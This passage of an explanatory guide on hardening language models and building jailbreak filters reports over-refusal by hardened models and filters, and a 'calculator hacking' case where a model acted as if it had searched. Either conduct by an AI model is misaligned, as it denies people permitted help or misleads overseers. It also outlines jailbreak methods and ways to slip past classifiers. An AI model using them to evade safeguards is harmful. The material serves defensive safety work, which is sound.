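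Sometimes the fault lies in the reward model, which guides reinforcement learning by predicting how much people would like each answer. A common type of reward model calculates the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B as σ(score of A − score of B). If the refusal scores 1 and the unsafe answer scores 2, the predicted chance that people prefer the refusal is only 27%. Further training with this reward model would encourage the failure. Developers can check for this problem with little compute by scoring the recorded pairs before choosing a method. Correcting the scores may also prevent similar failures that the audit didn't find, but the language model won't change until the next round of reinforcement learning.

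### The PDPS fine-tuning experiment

Hajra and colleagues tested whether the varied failures found by PDPS, their method for selecting answers that differ in meaning, make better training data. They drew 64 answers per prompt with each of three search methods, using the unsafe answers as negative examples and the model's refusals as positive ones. They trained a separate copy of the model on each method's examples with GRPO for 25 epochs (passes through the data), using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They tested each copy with 64 plain samples per prompt. The original model had an ASR@64 of 0.75.

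| Source of the unsafe answers | ASR@64 after training | Drop from 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Diverse beam search | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| PDPS | 0.24 | 0.51 |

PDPS gave reductions 31% greater than plain sampling and 50% greater than beam search. The paper's summary gives these figures as 33% and 41%, but those percentages compare the rates that remained, which were 0.24 with PDPS, 0.36 with plain sampling and 0.41 with beam search.

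Hajra and colleagues don't name the model or the benchmark in this experiment. The starting rate of 0.75 matches their earlier result for Qwen2.5-7B on 100 requests from AdvBench, which they also used for several other tests. If they used the same model and requests here, PDPS found failures on 97 of the requests, beam search on 88 and plain sampling on 75. Covering more requests could then explain part of PDPS's advantage, but it can't explain all of it, because beam search covered more requests than plain sampling and still gave worse results. With 100 requests and one training run per method, the gap between 0.24 and 0.36 is also only about twice its standard error.

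The experiment leaves out most of what a developer would need to know before using the trained model. Hajra and colleagues don't report testing it on harmless requests or general ability. They don't say whether the test used new prompts, and after 25 passes through the data, the model could have memorized refusals to particular requests. A single automatic judge labeled the answers, with no human check. These gaps make the experiment weak evidence that the hardened model was better overall, though it is still good evidence that varied failures are worth collecting.

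### Whether the training works on new attacks

Markasserithodi and colleagues tested this directly. They gave their attacker model no examples of known jailbreaks, so it had to discover its own ways of rewording requests. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on those rewordings and another, by the same procedure, on prompts from PAIR, a known method in which a model keeps revising a request after each refusal. They then tested both copies against five known methods and scored how specific and convincing the harmful answers were. These are the changes in that score on 100 requests from the BeaverTails data set:

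| Attack used in the test | Trained on discovered rewordings | Trained on PAIR prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | −28% | −87% |
| TAP (a branching search over rewordings) | −46% | −9% |
| AutoDAN (repeated mutation of prompts) | −51% | −13% |
| PAP (persuasive arguments) | −49% | +1% |
| Translation into less common languages | −13% | −11% |

Training on PAIR prompts worked very well against PAIR but hardly at all against most other methods. Across both test sets, the average reduction was 43% after training on the discovered rewordings and 29% after training on PAIR prompts. If an audit collects all its failures with one search method, training on them may likewise protect mainly against that method.

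Even the broader training left gaps. On the other test set, JailbreakBench, the hardened model refused only 11% of PAIR's prompts, the same share as before, although its answers became less useful to an attacker. The training also slightly weakened the model's safety in other languages. Its score under translation rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is less safe.

The largest test of this kind comes from OpenAI. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model with about as much computing as the company uses for reinforcement learning on its main models, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. They trained on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested on the stronger half, and also kept some data sets and all coding tasks for agents out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests. Most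 of the attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working. The attacker had less practice with harmful requests, so the results are weaker evidence about the failures discussed here.

### How hardening causes over-refusal

If every training example pairs a suspicious-looking prompt with a refusal, the model can do well by refusing anything that looks suspicious. Gupta, Shah and Zhang measured the effect on two models, first training only on failures and then adding an equal number of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. The results for the prompts that failed most often were:

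| Model and training data | Attack success | Refusal of harmless look-alikes | Refusal of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Failures only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Failures and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Failures only | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Failures and look-alikes | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |

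Training on failures alone made the smaller model refuse more than half of plain harmless prompts, which would make it useless for most products. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data greatly reduced these refusals and lowered safety by only a few percentage points, but both models still refused far more than they did originally. When Gupta, Shah and Zhang picked failures at random instead of using the most frequent ones, also with look-alikes added, the 8B model refused fewer harmless look-alikes (30.0%) but attacks succeeded more often (7.9%). Choosing the most frequent failures may therefore just trade helpfulness for safety.

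The audit used 64 answers per prompt to find failures, but the test after training used only one greedy answer per prompt, so the 2.1% result gives little information about rare failures.

It is fairly clear that models start refusing ordinary requests because safety training also links refusals to the harmless wording in harmful requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video. The words "Can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless, but training pairs them, as well as the harmful part, with a refusal. To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. A model refused 4% of these cleaned-up requests before safety training and all of them after training on harmful requests alone. Refusals became less common as the wording moved further from the original requests.

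The cleaned-up requests also turned out to be excellent training data. Xue and colleagues trained two models with a loss of the form

α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests)

where α sets the balance between them. For the harmless part, they compared about 22,000 general instructions with just 248 cleaned-up requests. With the general instructions, a version of Llama 3 8B refused 96% of grade-school math problems. With the 248 matched requests, it refused 1%. Attack success on one benchmark was 8.0% with the matched requests, against 1.4% with the general ones and 86% before training. Both models started without safety protections, so the effects may be smaller for a model that already handles most requests well.

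Developers should write a similar but harmless prompt for every confirmed failure, such as a request for a testimonial video with real customers, and train the model to answer it fully. General instructions can also help preserve other skills, but they test over-refusal poorly. The model from *CHASE* refused none of 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of general instructions that had also supplied its harmless training examples. Yet it answered only 44% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. It did worst on harmless questions about games and fiction, answering 8%. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Markasserithodi and colleagues had expected LoRA to protect the model's other abilities because it leaves the original weights fixed, but the added weights can evidently still harm those abilities.

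Over-refusal can also appear early. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a small model's chance of refusing an ordinary prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. Developers should measure refusals several times during a run, while they can still change the data mix or stop training.

Reinforcement learning can penalize over-refusal directly. In Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, the model lost reward both for harmful answers and for refusing harmless prompts, which made up half of the training data. Llama 3.1 8B became much safer and still answered 95% of XSTest's safe prompts, slightly more than before. Another hardening method in their comparison nearly eliminated harmful answers but cut that figure from 92% to 0.4%. The self-play training did reduce conversation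 quality, with Qwen2.5-14B's win rate in an automated comparison with GPT-4o falling from 37% to 21%. Adding supervised examples of good conversation raised the win rate to 38%, but attack success on a set of jailbreak prompts was 37% with those examples and 27% without them.

### Repeating the search after training

A model trained on its failures fails in different ways from the original, so records of the earlier failures gradually become less useful. MART, a method from 2023, alternates between automated attacks and further training. Newer experiments show that repeating this cycle keeps helping for several rounds, with smaller gains each time.

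Markasserithodi and colleagues ran three rounds, retraining both the attacker and the model in each. The model's average harmfulness score against the five known attack methods fell from 0.479 to 0.272, then 0.162, then 0.115. It improved less against the retrained attacker, where the average score fell from 0.47 for the original model to 0.24 after one round and 0.22 after two, so nearly all the measured benefit came from the first round. The retrained attacker's share of successful attacks rose from 51% to 76% over the same period, but the answers it obtained were much vaguer. The figures for over-refusal and conversation quality come from the first round, so later rounds could have made both worse.

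Liu, Jiang and colleagues updated the attacker and the model continuously instead of in separate rounds. For Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on the set of jailbreak prompts fell from 74% to 51% with a fixed collection of attacks and to 37% with attacks that changed as the model improved. Updating the model also kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed model used one tactic in 86% of its attempts, but no tactic exceeded 30% when the attacker and model were trained together. The hardened Qwen model still failed against 66% of attacks from a method that plans whole conversations, down from 76%.

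OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training every main model since GPT-5.2. In one test, each new model from GPT-5.3 onward resisted prompt injections better than the last, and attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time. The models changed in other ways too, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to training with GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues expect each safer model to help train a stronger attacker, which would find harder examples for the next model.

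Each round takes more work as failures get rarer, because the search needs more answers and a larger share of the judge's flags are false. This is the best argument for using more efficient searches, such as PDPS, inside the training loop. A developer should stop when a new search finds few new kinds of failure, or when the harm from added over-refusal would outweigh the safety benefit of another round.

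### Suppressing a behavior or removing the knowledge

All of these methods make unsafe answers less likely but may leave the knowledge used in those answers in the model. Someone who has the weights can often undo the training. Liu, Jiang and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B refused 97% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, while a version with its safety training removed refused 12%.

Developers can instead leave hazardous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed biology text that could help with weapons, then trained models on the remaining data. The filtering did not affect general ability, and the models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training. Filtering also worked well when combined with a safeguard added after the main training.

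The Chinese company Moonshot tried a similar approach with hacking. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced in October 2026. On a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It failed twice as often but still did better than its predecessor. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) adds that Moonshot acknowledges the model can still find security flaws.

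The two cases probably differ because finding a software flaw depends largely on general coding and reasoning, which Moonshot deliberately kept, while dangerous work in biology may depend more on specialized facts that a model can't easily work out for itself. Even in biology, a model that can search the web may be able to look up what its training left out. Removing data also won't do much to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm or agreeing with a delusion, since neither requires special knowledge.

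Removing the data is most valuable for models with public weights, because the developer can't update every copy or put a filter in front of it. But an audit of a finished model usually comes too late for this, since the developer would have to repeat the most expensive part of training. The developer can harden the current model and use the harm categories in the audit's records to decide which data to leave out when training the next one.

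## Building jailbreak filters from the failures found

Hardening makes failures rarer but doesn't eliminate them. A filter can stop the remaining ones by blocking a request or cutting off an answer. The developer can retrain a filter without changing the model, so this is often the quickest way to fix a failure that testers find shortly before release. The main difficulty is that nearly all requests are harmless, so even a very accurate filter can raise many more false alarms than correct ones.

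### Five checks

A full detection pipeline has five parts. The first three run while the user waits, and the other two run later on requests the model has already handled.

| Check | What it examines | Audit findings that can improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The request and the earlier conversation | Wordings and conversation tactics that often make the model fail |
| Output classifier | The answer, as the model writes it | Confirmed unsafe answers, and safe answers to the same prompts |
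| Activation probe | The model's internal values as it reads and writes | The same answers, run through the model again to record those values |
| Account review | One user's requests over days or weeks | Logs of the audit's own repeated and reworded attempts |
| Human review | The cases that the other checks rank as most serious | Confirmed failures, typical false flags and severity ratings |

Chatbots show their answers as they write them, so an output classifier has to judge each answer before it is complete. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to estimate at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. Every token is another chance for a false alarm, so the developer has to measure false alarms per answer. If each of 500 tokens had an independent 1-in-100,000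 chance of triggering a false alarm, the classifier would cut off about 0.5% of harmless answers.

An activation probe takes internal values that the model already computes, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this takes about 377,000 operations per token for a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes also often detect problems earlier than classifiers that read text. But a probe is fitted to one model's internal values, so the developer will probably need to retrain it after hardening the model.

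### Why the unsafe answer is a better example than the prompt

Suppose the parent's question about a painkiller dose leads to a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An input classifier that learned to block the question would protect one parent in 10,000 and turn away the other 9,999, who would have got a good answer.

A plainly harmful request that gets an unsafe answer once in 10,000 tries is more reasonable to block, but the audit has taught the developer little about it, because the developer already knew the request was harmful. The low failure probability also applies only to that exact wording. The best examples for an input classifier are harmful requests in wordings that often get unsafe answers, such as the riskiest rewrites that Angell and colleagues tested.

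Even a rare unsafe answer is useful, because it is an example of text that the model can write and the filter has to stop. The audit also supplies thousands of safe answers to the same question. Training the filter's classifier on both kinds teaches it to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Without the safe answers, it might learn to treat any mention of painkillers as dangerous.

Some unsafe answers, such as an adult dose recommended for a small child, look harmless when read without the request. To catch these failures, the developer needs an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

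### Turning one failure into many examples

An audit may confirm only a few failures of a given kind, too few to train a classifier well. The developer can multiply them in five steps:

1. Describe the failure in a sentence, such as "gives an adult dose for a small child".
2. Have a language model write new cases with other medicines, ages and symptoms.
3. Paraphrase each case and translate it into other languages.
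4. Write a harmless counterpart to each, changing only what makes it unsafe. Here that means giving the correct dose.
5. Have people check a sample, since a paraphrase can accidentally correct the dose and a translation can lose it.

Ten new cases, each in five wordings and four languages, give 200 unsafe examples and 200 harmless counterparts. But they all come from one failure, so they are much less informative than 200 separate discoveries. Like rewrites of a single request, they should all go into the same set, either training or test.

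Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, showed how much generating variants of a known attack can help. They used six jailbreak strategies against three models, each behind an input classifier. For each strategy, they had a language model summarize how one successful attack worked, then apply the same approach to other harmful requests. This produced up to 1,000 variants per strategy for retraining the classifier.

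The retrained classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% on altered versions of the strategies. Averaged over both kinds, the success rate was about 1.3%. It was 12% when Peng and colleagues trained on repeated copies of the original attacks, so most of the improvement over that figure came from the variety of the training attacks. They also had a language model write text-matching rules, which worked well against familiar attacks but much worse against altered ones.

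The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. But the harmless requests used for training and testing all came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may partly have learned to recognize WildChat text. Their method also assumes that a developer can notice attacks after release and respond before they do much damage. Responding after release is too late if a single answer can cause serious harm. A many-sample audit can supply training examples before release.

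### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, start from written rules rather than observed failures. Their "constitution" lists what the classifiers should allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what they should block, such as help with buying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category. Software then paraphrases and translates them, varies the system prompt and adds jailbreak wording. Another model invents further attacks. Adding more training data and more types of alteration generally made the classifiers more accurate.

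When an audit uncovers a new kind of failure, the developer can add a category for it to the filter's rules, use the confirmed unsafe answers as examples for generating synthetic ones, and add a matching category of harmless requests.

Anthropic first tested a prototype with an input classifier and an output classifier. It invited 405 people through the security company HackerOne to find a universal jailbreak, one technique that works on nearly all questions in a subject. About 183 actively participated, spending roughly 4,700 hours in total. None of them reported a jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for a real product.

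Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons and tested it automatically. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised refusals of real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. The refusal increase represents only about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested. Anthropic later acknowledged that a bounty program had produced one universal jailbreak against this first generation of classifiers.

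### The 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues found that people could get past separate input and output classifiers by making the request and the answer each look harmless on its own. They replaced the two classifiers with one that judges the whole exchange, which was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run. They then reduced the compute by having a lighter classifier screen every exchange and pass on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, an activation probe does the screening.

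The probe's score is an average over recent tokens, so one odd word can't stop an answer. Its training puts most weight on the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so that it doesn't learn to treat the innocent opening of a harmful answer as harmful. When the score is high enough, a larger classifier scores the exchange, and the final decision depends on a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier.

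Participants in a bounty program attacked each version, and Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| Version | Relative computing cost | Share of real requests refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
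| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The clearest result is that the final version used about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. It sent only about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it added roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

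The improvement in safety is less certain. At the vulnerability rate of the version with two classifiers in sequence, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one vulnerability about half the time, so the final version may be no safer. Even at the oldest version's rate, that would happen about 12% of the time. The bounty's rules and questions also changed between versions.

Testers found no universal jailbreak against the final version in about 1,700 hours. Testers in the bounty for the previous version also found none, but experts outside the program later broke that version with a lot of effort and automated tools. Jailbreaks may therefore exist even when a bounty finds none, just as a model may still produce unsafe outputs when a sampling run finds none.

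Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% reduction from the 0.38% in 2025. The reduction from the 0.073% in the table is only about a third, and both intermediate versions refused less. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system recorded its decisions on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without enforcing them.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will flag 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. Only about 9% of its flags are correct, even though it classifies 99.9% of all requests correctly. Judges in an audit have the same problem, but a filter's false flags interrupt people's work.

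The developer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the filter will then miss more harmful requests. These invented figures show the trade-off for the same million requests:

| Setting | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Middle threshold | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| High threshold | 80 | 100 | 44% |
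| Two stages | 95 | 500 | 16% |

In the last row, a first stage that uses little compute flags 99 harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, about 50,000. It passes them to a second classifier instead of blocking them, so a mistaken flag alone doesn't affect users. The second classifier blocks 96% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. Together, the two stages catch as many harmful requests as the middle threshold with half the false alarms, and the second classifier, which uses more compute, runs on only 5% of the traffic.

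The second stage's 1% false positive rate has to be measured on harmless requests that the first stage has flagged. These look more dangerous than other harmless requests, so a rate measured on ordinary traffic will be too low. The second stage can't catch harmful requests that the first stage misses, so the first stage needs a low threshold.

Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false refusals, then tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Checking a very low limit takes many harmless requests, because at a false positive rate of 0.05%, 5,000 of them would produce only two or three false flags on average.

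Anthropic made a much more cautious choice for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The filters block some harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution. Anthropic calls these requests a "safety margin" and says it made this margin larger than for earlier models. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the company expected fewer than 5% of sessions to trigger the filters, and that an immunologist triggered them with standard cancer terminology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" also triggered them, although the question worked normally soon afterwards.

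A developer can also make false alarms less disruptive. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, flagged requests to Fable 5 go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told. Someone whose question about protein is wrongly flagged still gets an answer. This works well when the danger comes from the stronger model's abilities, but it wouldn't help with a failure such as encouraging self-harm, which a weaker model may do just as often.

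### How often a failure gets past both

Suppose the model gives an unsafe answer once in 1,000 tries and the filter misses 5% of unsafe answers. It's tempting to multiply the two and conclude that one try in 20,000 gets through. The correct formula is

chance of an unsafe answer × chance that the filter misses *this model's* unsafe answers

Multiplying the model's failure rate by the filter's miss rate gives the rate at which unsafe answers get through only if the filter's misses are unrelated to the way the model fails. The miss rate usually comes from a test set, which may contain mostly obvious harm. Suppose the model gives an unsafe answer once in 1,000 tries and the filter misses 5% of the harmful answers in its test set. Multiplying the two rates predicts that an unsafe answer gets through once in 20,000 tries. But if nine in ten of the model's failures hide harmful instructions in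 a story, and the filter misses 60% of those and 2% of the rest, it misses 54% overall. An unsafe answer then gets through about once in 1,850 tries, more than ten times as often as predicted.

This kind of overlap is likely if the developer uses the same records to harden the model and to train the filter, because both will improve on the same failures. The remaining failures will tend to be of kinds missing from those records. The developer should therefore measure the filter's miss rate on new unsafe answers from the hardened model. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. For example, five misses in 100 answers are consistent with a true miss rate from about 2% to 11%.

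Filters that work in different ways are less likely to miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on people's jailbreak attempts, a probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. However, the researchers chose the weights on the same data they tested on, so the gain looks somewhat larger than it is.

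Sharma and colleagues measured how much protection each layer added, using a sample of prompts from their first bounty. About 14% succeeded against a model with safety training alone, 2% after they added an input classifier, and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. Because they tested the layers together, they didn't have to assume how the layers' errors are related.

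### Repeated attempts

An input classifier normally gives the same result for the same text, so a user can't get past it by repeating a blocked request. Repetition can work against an output classifier because it checks a new answer each time. If one try in 20,000 gets through, a user who tries 20,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, and checking each request separately won't reveal anything unusual about the last one.

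Repeated attempts to get unsafe answers are easy to spot when the developer looks at the whole account. If the filter misses 5% of unsafe answers at random, it will block 19 on average before it misses one. If the developer suspends the account as soon as the filter has blocked three, the chance that an unsafe answer has got through by then is 1 − 0.95^3, or 14%, however many tries the user had planned. This protection is much weaker against failures that the filter usually misses, because few of them are blocked and counted toward the suspension.

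With a false positive rate of 0.1%, an ordinary user who sends 100 requests in a month has about a 1 in 6,500 chance of getting three or more false flags. This assumes the flags are independent, but a nurse who asks about overdoses every day could easily get three in a week. A person should therefore read the conversations before the developer closes an account, even if software pauses it first. The developer should also compare requests across accounts, since a determined misuser can open several.

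Some misuse is visible only across several requests because each one is harmless by itself. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor versions on about 6,200 simulated conversations with AI agents, including prompt injections and attacks in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored a harmful conversation above a harmless one 95% of the time for split tasks and 99% for prompt injections. Monitors that looked for harmful content did so only 52% of the time for prompt injections, which is close to chance.

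Detecting the attack at the right moment was harder. Pramod and colleagues counted a detection only if the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. All the monitors did poorly on split tasks by this measure. An earlier flag interrupts work that is still innocent, and a later one can't undo a data theft, though it can still help a reviewer close the account. The tests also allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would get about 100,000 false alarms, so the results don't show how well the monitors would work at a practical threshold.

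Anthropic uses a cheaper method to choose conversations for later review. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system, in use since June 2026, in which Claude assesses each conversation for harm right after answering. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't block anything. On Fable 5, the system found 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

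That false positive rate would be too high for blocking, but it's acceptable for deciding what to examine more closely. The 78% doesn't count harm that the expensive classifier also missed. A model that has just been jailbroken into giving an unsafe answer may also fail to classify it as unsafe, so this check is most useful alongside a separate classifier.

### What people review

At two minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 36 hours to read the 1,095 flags from the single filter in the earlier example, and about 20 hours to read the 595 from the two-stage filter. Most developers will need to rank flags by severity and by how many other flags the account has, and read the highest-ranked first. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the rest. Developers can train the filters on the reviewers' decisions, using false alarms as harmless examples and newly confirmed failures as unsafe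 ones.

People also need to check that the filters are running at all. In Sharma and colleagues' first bounty, a software fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which briefly looked like a universal jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much larger gap. Anthropic later used a model to scan the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the model. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

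Reviewers read only 30 of the roughly 380 transcripts from deliberate testing. All 30 were clean, but nearly one in ten of the whole group could still be a problem. This group most needed a close look, because Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning misuse could probably have got a job as a tester with one of its contractors. A developer can catch gaps like this sooner by regularly sending a few known test cases through every route to the model, including those only staff and contractors use, and confirming that the filters flag them.

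## Retesting, and what a clean result does not show

After hardening a model and training its filters, the developer needs to know whether the repair also prevents failures that nobody has found yet. Rerunning the original audit can't show this, because the model has trained on those prompts and will probably pass them whether or not it has become safer in general. A retest needs new prompts, and preferably a new search method and judge.

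### How to run the retest

1. Freeze the model, system prompt, filters and sampling settings, and write down which results would block the release.
2. Sample answers to the held-out prompts from both the old model and the repaired one, drawing at least as many per prompt as in the original audit.
3. Search the same prompts with a method that supplied none of the training data.
4. Label the answers with a judge that played no part in the repair. People then confirm the flags without knowing which model wrote each answer.
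5. Do this once with the filters on and once with them off.
6. Give both models held-out harmless prompts, including ones that resemble harmful requests.
7. Run a shorter version on several checkpoints, the copies of the model that the developer saves during training.

Retesting with a new search method matters because hardening a model with one attack method may protect it mainly against that method, as the *CHASE* experiments showed. A retest with the same method could then make the hardening look nearly completely successful.

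The new judge matters because training rewards whatever the old judge accepts, including its mistakes. Business Standard reports that Anthropic cautioned that a judge may pass a harmful answer because the answer also contains a warning. Suppose hardening leaves the true failure probability at 1 in 1,000 but teaches the model to begin half of its unsafe answers with a warning. If the judge passed all of those answers, the measured failure rate would halve. Judges can also favor longer answers. They can favor models from their own developer too, so the new judge should come from a different company than the tested model.

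The run without filters shows whether hardening worked. If 24 prompts fail in that run and none fail with the filters on, the product's safety depends on the filters. The checkpoint tests can show whether later training, for example on coding, has weakened an earlier repair.

### Why reused prompts make the score look better

The model may have just memorized refusals to the prompts it was trained on. Testing with new wordings of those prompts doesn't fully solve this, so all versions of a request should go in the same set, either training or test.

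Reusing prompts that failed can also make an unchanged model look safer. Suppose 100 prompts each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each answer, and testers draw 1,000 answers to each prompt. About 63 prompts will fail at least once. If the testers draw another 1,000 answers to each of those 63 from the same model, only about 40 will fail again. The apparent improvement of 37% comes entirely from retesting prompts selected because they had failed. About 23 of the 37 prompts that passed the first time would fail in a second test, but a retest of known failures leaves them out.

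Even held-out prompts lose their value if the developer keeps using them to choose between versions. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally safe, with a true ASR@1,000 of 12%, and their measured scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. The lowest of the ten scores will then be about 8.5% on average. The effect is smaller when all the checkpoints answer the same prompts, because they then share part of the error. The developer should still use one held-out set to choose the checkpoint and another, unused set to measure the published figure.

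### A before-and-after comparison

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 answers to each of 200 held-out harmful prompts, before and after hardening. People confirm at least one unsafe answer for 60 prompts before and 24 after. Of these, 18 failed both times, 42 failed only before and 6 failed only after. The improvement is (42 − 6)/200, or 18 percentage points. Because both models answered the same prompts, its standard error is

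√(42 + 6 − (42 − 6)²/200) / 200 ≈ 3.2 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 12 to 24 points. The developer also gives both models 400 harmless prompts and samples one answer per prompt from each. Four prompts get a refusal both times, four only before the fix, and 18 only after it.

| Held-out test | Before | After | Change, with 95% interval |
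|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts with a confirmed failure | 60 of 200 (30%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | −18 points (−24 to −12) |
| Harmless prompts refused | 8 of 400 (2%) | 22 of 400 (5.5%) | +3.5 points (+1 to +6) |

Hardening clearly both helped and increased over-refusal. If users send 20,000 harmless requests like these a day, the model will refuse about 700 more of them than before. The failures on the six prompts that failed only after hardening could be due to bad luck or new weaknesses. The developer can find out which by drawing several thousand more answers to those six prompts from both models.

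The interval for the share of *answers* that are unsafe needs more care. Suppose the hardened model gave 100 unsafe answers out of 200,000, or 0.05%, and 77 of them came from one prompt. Treating all the answers as independent gives an interval of 0.04% to 0.06%. That is far too narrow, because another set of 200 prompts might contain three prompts like that one, or none.

Bootstrapping whole prompts gives a better interval. Software draws a set of 200 prompts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. It does this thousands of times. The worst prompt is missing from 37% of the sets, and the middle 95% of the rates run from about 0.01% to 0.13%. Even this interval may be too narrow, because a bootstrap can't include a kind of prompt that was never in the test.

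### Inputs that nobody tried

The held-out prompts usually come from the same people and auditor models as the training prompts, so they can miss the same situations. Statistical forecasts for unseen prompts don't solve this, because they assume new prompts resemble the tested ones. Real conversations include situations that testers didn't think of, which is another reason to use OpenAI's replay method, deployment simulation.

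The method picks a random user message from a recent conversation, keeps everything through that message and deletes the rest. The unreleased model then writes the next answer. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehavior, and graders estimate how often each known kind occurs. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to check how accurate the forecasts were.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 releases. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehavior, the forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The audit would also have found "calculator hacking", the one significant new form of misbehavior in ChatGPT during the period, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.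 The researchers call this finding limited evidence because it involves only one behavior, and a fairly common one.

Over all 20 types of misbehavior, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, when the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers trace most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

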